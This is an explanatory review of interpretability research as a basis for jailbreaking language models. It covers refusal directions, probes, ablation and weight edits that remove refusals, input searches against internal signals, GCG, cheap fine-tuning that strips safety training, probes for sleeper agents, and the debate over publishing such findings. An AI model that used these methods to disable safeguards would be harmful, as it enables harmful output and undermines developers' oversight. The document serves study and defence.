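# Interpretability signals as targets for adversarial attacks on language models

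## Signals inside a language model and how they become targets

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network. In large language models, the networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, researchers have found internal quantities that track safety behaviour. The best known is a direction in the model's internal numbers. Harmful and harmless requests differ along this direction on average, and it influences whether the model refuses. Developers hope to use such quantities to monitor and correct their models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) compares the shift towards studying model internals to psychology's move from behaviourism, which looked only at what people did, to cognitive neuroscience.

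An attacker can use the same quantities. Suppose someone wants a jailbreak, meaning an input or modification that makes a model comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse. That person can have a program search for text that lowers the internal quantity associated with refusal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls interpretability techniques "inherently dual-use" because an analysis of how a model refuses can help someone repair the refusal or get around it. Researchers disagree about which side gains more, and so about how much they should publish.

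### What there is to measure

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers (GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, has 12). The list for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. In the transformer, the design of most current language models, each layer adds to the list instead of replacing it, so the activation at any layer is the starting list plus everything that earlier layers have added. If an early layer adds information that marks a request as harmful, later layers can use it, and so can anyone with access to the activations. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every possible next token.

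Some of what a layer adds comes from a small network that processes each token separately. The rest comes from attention, which moves information between tokens. For each token, an attention head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, and these weights sum to one. The table of weights for all the tokens is the head's attention pattern. If the head assigns a weight of 0.7 to one word when processing the last token of a request, most of what it adds at that token comes from that word. Each layer has several heads, each with its own pattern.

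An interpretability signal is any quantity read from a language model's internals that tracks something about the model's behaviour. It can be an activation, an attention weight, or a score computed from activations. Researchers usually prefer scores that combine many numbers, because a single number in an activation often responds to several unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a number that rises for pictures of cats and for pictures of cars. A fixed combination of numbers is called a direction, and much of the field assumes that concepts correspond to directions. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

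### A worked example in two dimensions

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses only two, and all its figures are invented. A researcher records the activation at the end of each of four requests, two harmful and two harmless.

| Request | Activation | Projection on refusal direction | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (5, 3) | 5.8 | 8 |
| Harmful B | (7, 5) | 8.6 | 12 |
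| Harmless C | (1, 2) | 2.0 | 3 |
| Harmless D | (3, 0) | 2.4 | 3 |
| New request E | (4, 4) | 5.6 | 8 |

The two harmful activations average (6, 4) and the two harmless activations average (2, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the refusal direction, (4, 3). Its length is 5, by Pythagoras, so dividing it by 5 gives (0.8, 0.6), the same direction with length one.

The researcher measures how far a new activation points along the direction by taking the dot product, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For request E, this gives a projection of 4 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 5.6. The projections average 7.2 for the harmful pair and 2.2 for the harmless pair, so the halfway mark is 4.7 and E falls on the harmful side.

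A probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a property (here harmfulness), computes a similar number differently. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Training sets the weights and the threshold. One standard method picks the dividing line that leaves the widest gap between the two groups, and for these four points it sets both weights to 1 and the threshold to 5.5. Request E scores 8, which is again on the harmful side.

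The probe's weights also form a direction, (1, 1), about eight degrees from the refusal direction (4, 3), so the probe and the projection measure nearly the same thing. They can still disagree on borderline cases. An activation of (4, 2) has a projection of 4.4, just under the halfway mark, but a probe score of 6, just over the threshold.

A real model has many candidate directions, one for each combination of layer and token position, and researchers have to choose among them. A harder problem is that a probe can be accurate without revealing how the model works. Barez and colleagues list several ways this can happen. For example, the probe may have learned something that only correlates with the property, or it may have found information that no later layer uses. One check is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and measure its accuracy. To learn whether the model relies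 on a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see how the model's behaviour changes.

An attacker who lowers a signal that the model does not use will not change its refusal. Even a direction that does influence refusal may not be the model's only representation of it. Barez and colleagues give this caveat about the refusal direction specifically.

### Four things to do with a signal

The simplest way to use an internal signal is to read it, by computing the projection or the probe score without changing the model or the input. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues examined a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger in the input switches on. They built a direction from a few pairs of contrasting statements unrelated to the trigger. Projections onto that direction ranked triggered inputs above ordinary ones more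 than 99% of the time. Developers can use the same kind of reading as a safeguard in a deployed product.

One can also edit the model along the signal. Subtracting the part of request E's activation, (4, 4), that lies along the refusal direction leaves (−0.48, 0.64), whose projection is zero. The probe score also drops, from 8 to 0.16. Removing a component or direction from a model's computation to see what changes is called ablation. Adding the direction instead moves harmless request C from (1, 2) to (5, 5), well inside the harmful region, although its wording is unchanged. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did both to 13 chat models. Ablating the direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

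In an input search, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and varies the text. The attacker can't set an activation directly, because it depends on the text. Instead, a program proposes changes to the wording, measures the signal, keeps the changes that move it in the desired direction, and repeats. In the example, it might find a version of request E whose activation is (2, 2) and whose projection is 2.8, on the harmless side. The signal has become the optimisation's objective, which is the number it tries to make as small or as large as possible. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) ran searches of this kind with the projection onto a refusal direction as the objective. *Refusal Before Decoding* (2026) reports searches that used the score of a refusal probe. On two small open models, these did at least as well as a standard search that does not use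 an internal signal, and took roughly half the time when the probe was in an early layer.

Finally, a person can use the signal as an explanation of the model and devise an attack by hand, without running any optimisation. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that searching a model's components for weaknesses takes time and considerable experience, so they set out to automate it. Their method is a boundary case, because it uses interpretability but no internal signal guides the search. They identified the components that GPT-2 Small uses to predict three-letter acronyms, then had a program search for inputs that made the model fail at this task. The program optimised directly for wrong answers. They used interpretability to narrow the task down beforehand and to identify the components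 at fault afterwards.

Papers and commentary sometimes confuse these uses and take evidence for one as evidence for another. Only the search uses the signal as an objective. Editing is the usual comparison because it shows what happens when the signal is completely removed, and Cakar and colleagues treat its success rate as a ceiling for their searches. An attack by editing shows that the model depends on the signal, but not whether any text could suppress the signal to the same degree or whether a program could find that text.

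### The alternative: aiming at the output

Most of the automated attacks in this literature do not aim at anything inside the model. They use an output-based objective, which comes only from the text the model is likely to produce. The reference point is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. It looks for a string of tokens to append to a harmful request, and it judges each candidate by how probable the model finds a fixed opening that signals compliance. The objective is the negative logarithm of that probability:

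L = −log p(compliant opening | request and appended string)

The search tries to minimize the objective, which is about 6.9 when the model gives the compliant opening a probability of 0.001 and about 0.7 when that probability is 0.5.

This objective targets only the opening of a response, but attackers want what comes after it, and a model can start out agreeably and then refuse or produce nonsense. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026), which proposes an attack with an objective of this sort, treats the mismatch as a core difficulty and calls it the "objective gap". Cakar and colleagues argue that output-based search targets the symptom of a jailbreak rather than the mechanism of refusal. They had two reasons to expect the internal signal to work better. It is closer to whatever causes the refusal, and a search against it might depend less on the wording of any one target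 phrase, because researchers compute a refusal direction from many different requests.

Both hopes are reasonable, but the internal signal is also a proxy. A low projection means that the activation resembles those of harmless requests. This doesn't guarantee that the model's output will be harmful, or even coherent.

Researchers tried both ideas on image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to a category, before trying them on chat assistants. In 2015 Sabour and colleagues, whose method the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes, altered a picture very slightly so that its activations in a middle layer resembled those of a picture from another category. Their objective did not include the network's final answer. Later attacks were designed by hand. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped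 what a classifier responds to and noticed that one of its detectors for great white sharks also responded to the red stitching on a baseball. When they pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the classifier's top answer became "great white shark". They tested ten such patches on 1,000 images each, and the patches produced the intended answer about two times in five. A year later, in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) wrote short logical formulas for what individual neurons detect and used them to design similar attacks. One neuron that counted towards "swimming hole" fired for water that was not blue, so they made the water blue, and several differently built networks switched to "grotto". Another picture, an igloo in a corridor, fooled only the network they had studied. They also misled a language network by adding the word "nobody" to a sentence.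 Carter and colleagues acknowledged that patches designed by optimisation work far more reliably than theirs, but the maps had helped them find weaknesses they had not known to look for.

### What the attacker can get at

How much of this an attacker can do depends on access. An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights and activations. Anyone can get this access to open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, because their developers put the weights online. Reading a signal, editing the model along it and searching against it all require white-box access to some model. An attacker who holds the weights also controls everything around the model. Arditi and colleagues point out that such an attacker can leave out the system prompt, the standing instructions, sometimes including safety rules, that a developer places before the conversation.

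At the other end, an attacker with query-only access can only send text and read the replies, as with most commercial chat assistants. Some attacks need only this access. One well-known method, which Chao and colleagues published in 2023, uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly based on the replies.

*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* assumes an intermediate level of access, in which the attacker can see the scores the model gives to possible next tokens but not its weights or activations. These scores are enough to compute an output-based objective, but not an internal one. GCG also has an output-based objective, but it needs the weights because it uses gradients (calculations of how the objective would respond to a change in each token) to decide which candidates to try. The access an attack needs is therefore separate from the quantity it targets, though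 the two are easy to confuse.

Attackers who lack the weights of the model they want to attack can still use interpretability in two ways. They can develop an attack on an open model and hope it also works on the closed one, which is called transfer. They can also design an attack by hand from other people's findings, which requires no access to any model's internals.

### What counts as a success

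Papers report results as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which the attack succeeds. What counts as success depends on the test. The simplest test searches the reply for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if there are none. A stricter test uses a classifier, another model that labels the reply as harmful or not. Arditi and colleagues report the two results separately, as a refusal score and a safety score, because phrase matching does not measure whether a reply is harmful or even makes sense.

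The difference can be enormous. Cakar and colleagues scored the same replies from one model, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, by phrase matching and with two harm classifiers, LlamaGuard and HarmBench:

| Condition | No refusal phrase found | LlamaGuard: harmful | HarmBench: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG, short run | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Ablation of the refusal direction | 98% | 54% | 62% |

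Phrase matching counts 39% of the harmful requests as successes even with no attack, presumably because the model refused in words that were not on the list. By the same measure, GCG appears to work on three requests out of four, but neither classifier found a single success. Cakar and colleagues ran GCG for only 200 steps, so this is weak evidence about longer runs. Only ablation produced much harmful content, and the two classifiers' success rates for it differ by eight percentage points on the same replies. In another experiment by Cakar and colleagues, on the smallest Gemma 3 model, phrase matching gave a success rate of 100% because the model had become incoherent and its output contained none of the listed refusal phrases.

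Phrase matching can also misclassify compliance as refusal when a model apologises and then complies. Classifiers are better, but text they label harmful may not help anyone do harm.

Success rates also depend on how an attack is tested. Some attacks append the same string to every request, while others search for a new string for each request, which takes more compute and is usually more effective. Papers differ in which requests they use, whether they include a system prompt, and how many attempts they allow. An attack that works on 10% of attempts has about a 65% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts, and a paper could report either figure as the success rate.

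*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published conclusions about which attack is stronger or which system is safer rest on comparisons of unlike quantities, or on measurements that do not capture what they are supposed to. The risk is particularly clear for attacks on internal signals, because a search that suppresses refusal may well remove the refusal phrases first. A test that looks only for those phrases will then record a success even if the model produces nothing harmful.

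## Three views on who gains from knowing how safeguards work

Better measurements of how well an attack works can't by themselves show who gains from research into safeguards, because that also depends on what attackers could do without the research and on what developers do with it. Bereska and Gavves acknowledge that such research could help either attackers or developers, as does *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop.

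Some argue that attackers gain more from knowing how safeguards work, others that defenders do, and others that the knowledge makes little difference to either. Few hold any of these views without qualification. The arguments come mostly from surveys, risk catalogues and forum posts. Some of the posts address a related but different question, so they are weaker evidence here than their titles suggest.

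### The case that attackers gain

If refusal depends on a particular mechanism, anyone who reads a paper that locates it learns what to interfere with. Barez and colleagues describe this risk for several kinds of finding. Attackers with access to a model can use a published account of its refusal circuit, the components that together produce refusals, to look for requests that don't activate it. Techniques for editing facts inside a model can insert falsehoods as readily as they correct errors. Steering vectors, directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, can induce harmful behaviour as easily as they suppress it. Barez and colleagues classify this danger as current, whereas they expect interpretability tools to start failing in deployed products later, in the near term.

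Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) list the same danger in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, a catalogue for people who write safety standards. They write that someone could identify the neurons that encode safety-related features and turn those neurons down. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey, adds that attackers could use interpretability to craft inputs that look normal but mislead the model. Its example doesn't fit this claim very well, because it involves further training that disrupts important neurons, not a crafted input. The other two accounts also describe what attackers could do, and neither cites an actual incident.

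The argument gets stronger once we consider that a defender has to close every route to harmful output, while an attacker needs only one. Suppose a model has 20 independent weak points and its developer closes each with 95% reliability. The chance that all 20 are closed is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. These figures are invented, but the chance of closing every weak point falls as the number of weak points grows.

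Interpretability research makes the problem look worse because it suggests that safety behaviour depends on few components. *ASGuard* (2025) reports that Zhou and colleagues traced much of a model's safety behaviour to a small set of attention heads and found that ablating even one could severely damage its safeguards. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), Yin, Han and Li intervened on eight heads and raised the attack success rate from 0% to over 95% on requests the model normally refused. Both teams edited the model, so their results don't show whether text alone could do the same.

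A developer can lower an attacker's odds by placing several safeguards in a row, so that an attack has to get past all of them. If three independent safeguards each miss one attack in ten, together they miss one in a thousand. Barez and colleagues recommend layering safeguards this way and testing them against adversaries who have full knowledge of them. Such testing matters because the one-in-a-thousand figure assumes independence. An attacker who understands all three safeguards may find an input that defeats them together, and an attacker who has the model's weights can leave out any safeguard outside the model.

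The remaining premise is that once people can download a model's weights, there is no way to roll back every copy. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens with a passage from the 2025 International AI Safety Report making this point. A developer who learns of a weakness can fix it in the next version, but the old version stays in circulation, and anyone can now read about its flaw.

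Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that disclosing software flaws usually helps security, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and it reaches users automatically. They contrast this with a researcher's 2003 discovery of how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. A company that runs a model on its own servers is like the software maker, while the developer of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded is closer to the lock maker.

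In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) argue for caution by default, partly because publication can't be undone. A researcher who withholds a finding can still publish it later.

None of this leads Barez and colleagues to oppose open research. Shevlane and Dafoe come closer, tentatively concluding that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch. They cite criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone, exploiting people's trust in a familiar voice. This reason applies only weakly to safeguards, because a jailbreak exploits the model itself, which its developer can retrain. But their point about the difficulty of distributing a repair applies fully to open-weight models.

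### The case that defenders gain

Defenders may have more to gain than attackers from understanding why jailbreaks work, because attackers can already find them without that understanding. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes this argument in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He writes that there are a huge number of ways to trick a model and that people can discover them only by trying. A developer who fixes them one at a time will always be behind. If developers could look inside the model, he suggests, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. He hopes future tools will make this possible, but estimates in the same essay that researchers have found only a small fraction of the concepts in even a small model.

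Developers also control training, so they can change the mechanism as well as study it. *ASGuard* describes a method based on the finding that many different jailbreaks suppress the same internal refusal feature. Yu and colleagues simulated the loss of that feature during training to harden the model's safeguards against it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) proposes similar training against ablation, and reports that it made both ablation and attacks that use further training less successful.

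Such methods are attractive because one repair might stop attacks that nobody has invented yet. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) applies this reasoning to jailbreaks that present a request in literary form. The same attacks worked on a wide range of models, so the weakness may come from properties the models share. The paper proposes interpretability research to find those properties and build defences that work across models.

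A developer may be able to detect an attack even when the model fails to refuse. Yin and colleagues found that successful attacks suppressed some attention heads while signals of harmfulness persisted in the middle layers, and they built a detector that reads these signals. They criticise most existing defences for treating the model as a black box or relying on shallow signals. In their view, knowing which signals survive an attack gives the defender information that the attack itself did not reveal.

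*The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* (Hobbhahn, 2022), a forum post by an AI safety researcher, gives the fullest argument that interpretability favors defenders, using an analogy from biosecurity. Researchers who create a dangerous virus to develop a vaccine put themselves at a disadvantage, because the virus certainly exists and the vaccine may fail. A vaccine against a whole family of viruses protects people without anyone creating a new virus. Hobbhahn argues that many forms of interpretability research resemble the broad vaccine.

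The post's "defender" is the field of alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, rather than someone protecting a model from jailbreaks. The opposing side is capabilities research, which makes the systems more powerful. Hobbhahn wanted to know whether interpretability would speed up dangerous AI more than it would help to control it. Applying the argument to jailbreaks is an inference, and some of the post's reasons fit jailbreaks better than others.

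Hobbhahn's reason that carries over best to jailbreaking is that alignment in the long run seems to require understanding the system in detail, whereas capabilities researchers can try things and keep whatever improves the results. Jailbreaking looks similar because trial and error can be enough for an attacker, but not for a developer who wants to rule out a class of failures. Hobbhahn also points out that interpretability tools work during training, before deployment. This applies to jailbreaking too, since developers can inspect and change a model before any attacker has it.

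Hobbhahn's remark that interpretability findings are fairly general is less useful here, because an attack based on a general finding may transfer between models as easily as ideas about circuits transferred from image networks to language models.

His main reason applies least well to safeguards. He argues that alignment researchers could act on a good interpretability tool immediately, while capabilities researchers would still have to turn its results into an improvement. With refusal, the attacker can be the one who acts sooner. Someone who has the weights can ablate a refusal direction as soon as they have computed it, while the developer has to design new training, check that the model still works, and get users to switch to the new version.

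Hobbhahn cautions that understanding one specific phenomenon very well "might have nearly no defender's advantage", while general methods such as circuit analysis have a clearer one. A refusal direction is a specific phenomenon, so his argument gives the least support to publishing the kind of finding that is most useful for jailbreaks.

Defenders also benefit from outsiders' help. Barez and colleagues note that openness lets independent researchers check results and discover failures that would otherwise stay hidden. Hobbhahn and Chan add that authors take more care when they know they will publish, and that readers can correct them. Shevlane and Dafoe describe an older version of this argument by the legal scholar Swire, who compared open-source software with military defences. He argued that publishing code helps defenders because flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and programmers fix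 them once they know about them, whereas an army has little to learn from outsiders about where it put its land mines.

Language models seem closer to the software. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, commercial developers frequently adopt techniques that others developed on open-weight models. But once a developer releases a model's weights, it no longer controls training, because anyone who downloads them can train the model again. The third position starts from this loss of control.

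### The case that little changes

Someone who wants harmful output will probably use the easiest method that works. If easy methods that don't require interpretability already exist, findings about refusal add little to the danger.

The usual example is fine-tuning, or further training on a fairly small dataset, which can undo a model's safety training even if the attacker doesn't know where refusal happens inside the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects several results. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 for under $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues did something similar to open models with roughly a hundred examples. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour even when the examples are harmless.

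Keeping the weights private doesn't necessarily prevent this, because some companies let customers fine-tune closed models online. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes an experiment that compromised a model's safety training through OpenAI's service with ten examples and for less than $0.20. Outside laboratories, users have fine-tuned numerous open-weight models to disable safeguards or perform harmful tasks, according to the November 2025 update.

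Attackers who can't train the model can still try jailbreaks that only require sending it text. The catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues includes jailbreaks that rely on role-play, very long inputs, or languages that were rare in safety training.

It is easy to overstate how much interpretability helps attackers, even those who have the weights. *SoK* (2025), an overview of jailbreaks against GPT and DeepSeek models, describes white-box attacks as typically highly effective and attributes this to the attacker's access to parameters, gradients and activations. But attackers can use that access without understanding the model. GCG, for example, requires the weights but no theory of refusal. Arditi and colleagues similarly don't think their own method substantially changes the risk from open-weight models.

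Some researchers doubt that interpretability matters much to either side. When Hobbhahn and Chan asked several colleagues for their opinions, Stephen Casper replied that much of this research might not be very relevant to engineers, whether they work on safety or on capabilities. Neel Nanda agreed that it had had little impact so far, but mostly because "we aren't very good at it", which implies that this could change. Both were writing in 2023, about capabilities and not jailbreaks. Hobbhahn and Chan expect the benefits and the dangers to grow together as the tools improve. If they are right, the limited impact so far is weak evidence about the future.

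The claim that cheap attacks need no interpretability is too strong, because one of them, refusal ablation, came out of interpretability research. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* counts it among the efficient options that attackers are likely to try before fine-tuning, since it requires no gradient-based training. A weaker claim still holds, which is that attackers would have reached much the same result by fine-tuning, at somewhat greater cost. A cost of $200 might put off a casual attacker but would not stop a determined one.

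The comparison may also shift, because developers are trying to build open-weight models that resist fine-tuning. If they succeed, fine-tuning will cost more and ablation will become relatively more attractive, unless the models are also defended against ablation. The price figures above come from experiments on Llama 2 and an OpenAI service, so they are weak evidence of what it would cost to attack a model built to resist fine-tuning.

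### Where the views part

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework helps locate the disagreement. They compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders, counting only what each side would not have had anyway. People who agree on this method can still reach opposite conclusions because they expect different answers to five questions.

An internal signal helps attackers only to the extent that it improves on a plainer attack. If a standard search succeeds on 60% of requests and a search guided by a refusal direction succeeds on 65%, with the same access and amount of computing, then publishing the direction has raised attackers' success rate by five percentage points. It might also have made attacks faster, which success rates wouldn't show. Anyone who thinks publication changes little is predicting that such differences are small, which can be tested.

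**Do attacks developed on open models work on closed ones?** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models. It also warns that attackers may use open models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models. These would be harder to find using the closed models alone, because providers monitor and control access. Gipiškis and colleagues also report that attacks transfer in some cases. Neither source separates attacks on internal signals from other attacks. The argument that attackers gain is much stronger if attacks on internal signals transfer well. If they transfer poorly, most of the damage falls on models whose safeguards any owner could already remove for a few hundred dollars or less.

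**How long do defences last?** Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a weakness is part of a system's foundations or whether a fairly superficial change would remove it. For refusal, nobody can tell from a single model. A model has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones to refuse selectively, so some internal difference will probably remain after any repair. Retraining might spread that difference over more components or move it elsewhere, and an attacker with the new weights could search for it again. The argument that defenders gain more from this knowledge therefore depends on repairs that withstand a second search.

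Soares (2023) argues in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* that researchers should keep findings private if they could significantly advance AI capabilities, and share them only within a network of people committed not to use them that way. Soares accepts that this would slow research down. A commenter on the post replied that the harm depends on whether interpretability is more like a single insight or like software. A small group can keep an insight to itself without tremendous harm, but software tools improve because thousands of people use them, complain and fix things. The exchange was about capabilities, but the distinction is also useful for safeguards, where a refusal direction is closer to a single insight and a toolkit for monitoring models is closer to software.

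Hobbhahn and Chan recommend keeping some tests for deception in reserve, but for a different reason. If developers train their models against every published test, a model may pass the tests and still deceive people in ways that the tests don't cover.

Keeping a finding secret does little good if attackers would soon discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that publication mainly helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use a finding but not to make it. Suppose that of 1,000 would-be attackers, 900 couldn't apply a paper's results and 20 would have discovered them independently. The paper helps the remaining 80. Also releasing software that anyone can run could raise that number to several hundred. The same reasoning applies to defenders, some of whom, such as large companies with their own research teams, might have found the result anyway.

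Researchers sometimes defend a publication by saying that another group would soon have published the same work. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this defence and ask what policy the researcher would want the whole field to follow. They also distinguish between reproducing a result and having the idea. After OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile, but they already knew what they were trying to reproduce. The distinction is especially sharp for the refusal direction, because anyone with the weights can compute it by subtracting one average from another once somebody has thought of doing so.

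## Refusal directions in models whose weights are public

People with access to a model's weights could already remove its refusals by fine-tuning before anyone published a way to compute a refusal direction. The new method matters to them only if it has some advantage over fine-tuning. It might take fewer resources, be easier to use, or work on models that resist fine-tuning.

### The two tests

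Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Some families had learned to refuse from example answers and others from people's preferences between answers, so the result doesn't depend on one style of safety training.

For each model, the researchers used small sets of harmful and harmless requests to compute candidate directions at many layers and token positions. They then tested the candidates on separate requests and kept the one that worked best. Removing it had to stop refusals, adding it had to cause them, and the model's other behaviour had to stay much the same. Because they picked the direction for these effects, the real evidence comes from requests they hadn't used to choose it.

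The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the refusal direction removed, they refused far fewer and often gave answers that a harm classifier flagged. Adding the direction while the models handled 100 harmless requests made them refuse those too. One Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

A signal that merely accompanied refusal would not have passed both tests, but the tests don't show what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent "harm" or "danger", with refusal as a consequence. They also call their work an existence proof and warn that the findings may not extend to larger or proprietary models.

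### Making the change permanent

Ablating a direction while a model runs requires software that intervenes at every step. Arditi and colleagues showed that a one-time change to the weights has exactly the same effect. They altered each part of the model that adds to the activations so that it could no longer add anything along the refusal direction. The edited model rarely refuses, and anyone with a copy can run it in ordinary software.

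They tested the edited models on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests with its own classifier. The table gives attack success rates for the six models with comparable results. They ran GCG, which searches for a string to append to the request, separately for each request.

| Model | No attack | Edited, with system prompt | Edited, without system prompt | GCG, with system prompt |
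|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% | 34.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% | not reported |

The system prompt greatly affected Llama 2's results. With it, the edited 70-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to fewer than one request in twenty, so it could still refuse after the edit. Further tests suggested that the prompts' wording alone doesn't explain the gap between Llama 2 and Qwen, although Llama 2's standard system prompt contains explicit safety rules and Qwen's is minimal. The two families may respond differently to system prompts.

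An attacker who has the weights can omit the system prompt, and without it the edit worked on 61% to 80% of requests in each of the six models. That is a high rate for a single change applied to every request, but the edited models still gave no harmful answer to many requests.

The edit also did little damage to the models' other abilities. For the largest model in each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, and some rose. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Scores there fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the topics models learn to refuse. Arditi and colleagues note that an earlier team saw a similar drop after removing refusals by fine-tuning. With either method, then, the model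 stays almost as useful to an attacker.

### What fine-tuning could already do

Arditi and colleagues estimate that their method can remove refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing. They concede that the method "marginally lowers the bar" but judge that it "does not substantially alter the risk profile" of releasing weights, because fine-tuning could already do the same.

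Earlier work supports them. In October 2023, eight months before their paper, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reported the experiment that cost under $200. Fine-tuning reduced the model's refusals from 744 to 5 out of 783 harmful requests, while its score on a general knowledge test rose from 62% to 63%. To make misuse harder, Lermen and colleagues withheld the altered weights, the training data and the exact method, but other groups had already published similar results.

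Lermen and colleagues counted refusals rather than harmful answers and used different requests, so comparing those 5 refusals with the edited Llama 2's 63% success rate doesn't establish that fine-tuning works far better.

Within weeks of Arditi and colleagues' paper, *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) made a fairer comparison between two kinds of fine-tuning, applied to Meta's Llama 3, and weights that Arditi and colleagues had edited. Standard fine-tuning removed the 70-billion-parameter model's refusals in 45 minutes on one processor, for under $2.50. A newer kind took about 30 minutes. All the methods left general ability nearly intact.

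So the computing for fine-tuning was at least as cheap, and the $5 figure was not a new low. But Volkov's price leaves out the training data, thousands of questions and answers from earlier projects, while the $200 that Lermen and colleagues spent included generating theirs. The edit needs harmful requests but no harmful answers and no training run, so a person doesn't have to write or find training data or know how to train a model without damaging it.

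That may not have been much trouble, because suitable data was easy to find. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, for models without working safeguards, usually called uncensored models. They also found 398 datasets with harmful content and another 161 with the refusals deleted.

Lin and colleagues also tested twelve uncensored models made by fine-tuning and twelve made by ablation. The fine-tuned models replied without a refusal phrase to 78% of harmful requests, up from 21% for the models they were made from. The ablated models did so for 68%, up from 13%. The increases were almost identical, and the replies had similar harmfulness scores. With only twelve models in each group, small differences are not meaningful, but a large advantage for either method would probably have shown up.

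A competent person with the weights therefore gained little beyond some convenience in 2024. The risk assessment seems right for that person and for the models of that time.

### Models built to resist tampering

The comparison could change if developers managed to block fine-tuning. Two of the methods researchers have developed to try this are common test cases. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and rewards the model for still refusing afterwards. SEAM trains a model so that harmful fine-tuning ruins its general abilities, leaving the attacker with a useless model. Both were designed on the assumption that the attacker will fine-tune.

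Kuo, Smith and Yadav dropped that assumption in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. They protected an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in several ways and attacked each version by fine-tuning and by removing a refusal direction. They also tried their own defence, which simulates ablation during training. Attack success rates on one set of harmful requests were as follows:

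| Protection | Fine-tuning | Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond ordinary safety training | 77% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73% | 98% |
| TAR | 50% | 83% |
| Training against ablation | 77% | 65% |
| TAR and training against ablation | 43% | 67% |

Ablation beat fine-tuning on every model whose developers had not trained it specifically to resist ablation. These figures suggest that the refusal direction is useful to someone who has the weights, especially when a defence has made fine-tuning harder. With TAR, switching from fine-tuning to ablation raised the success rate by 33 percentage points.

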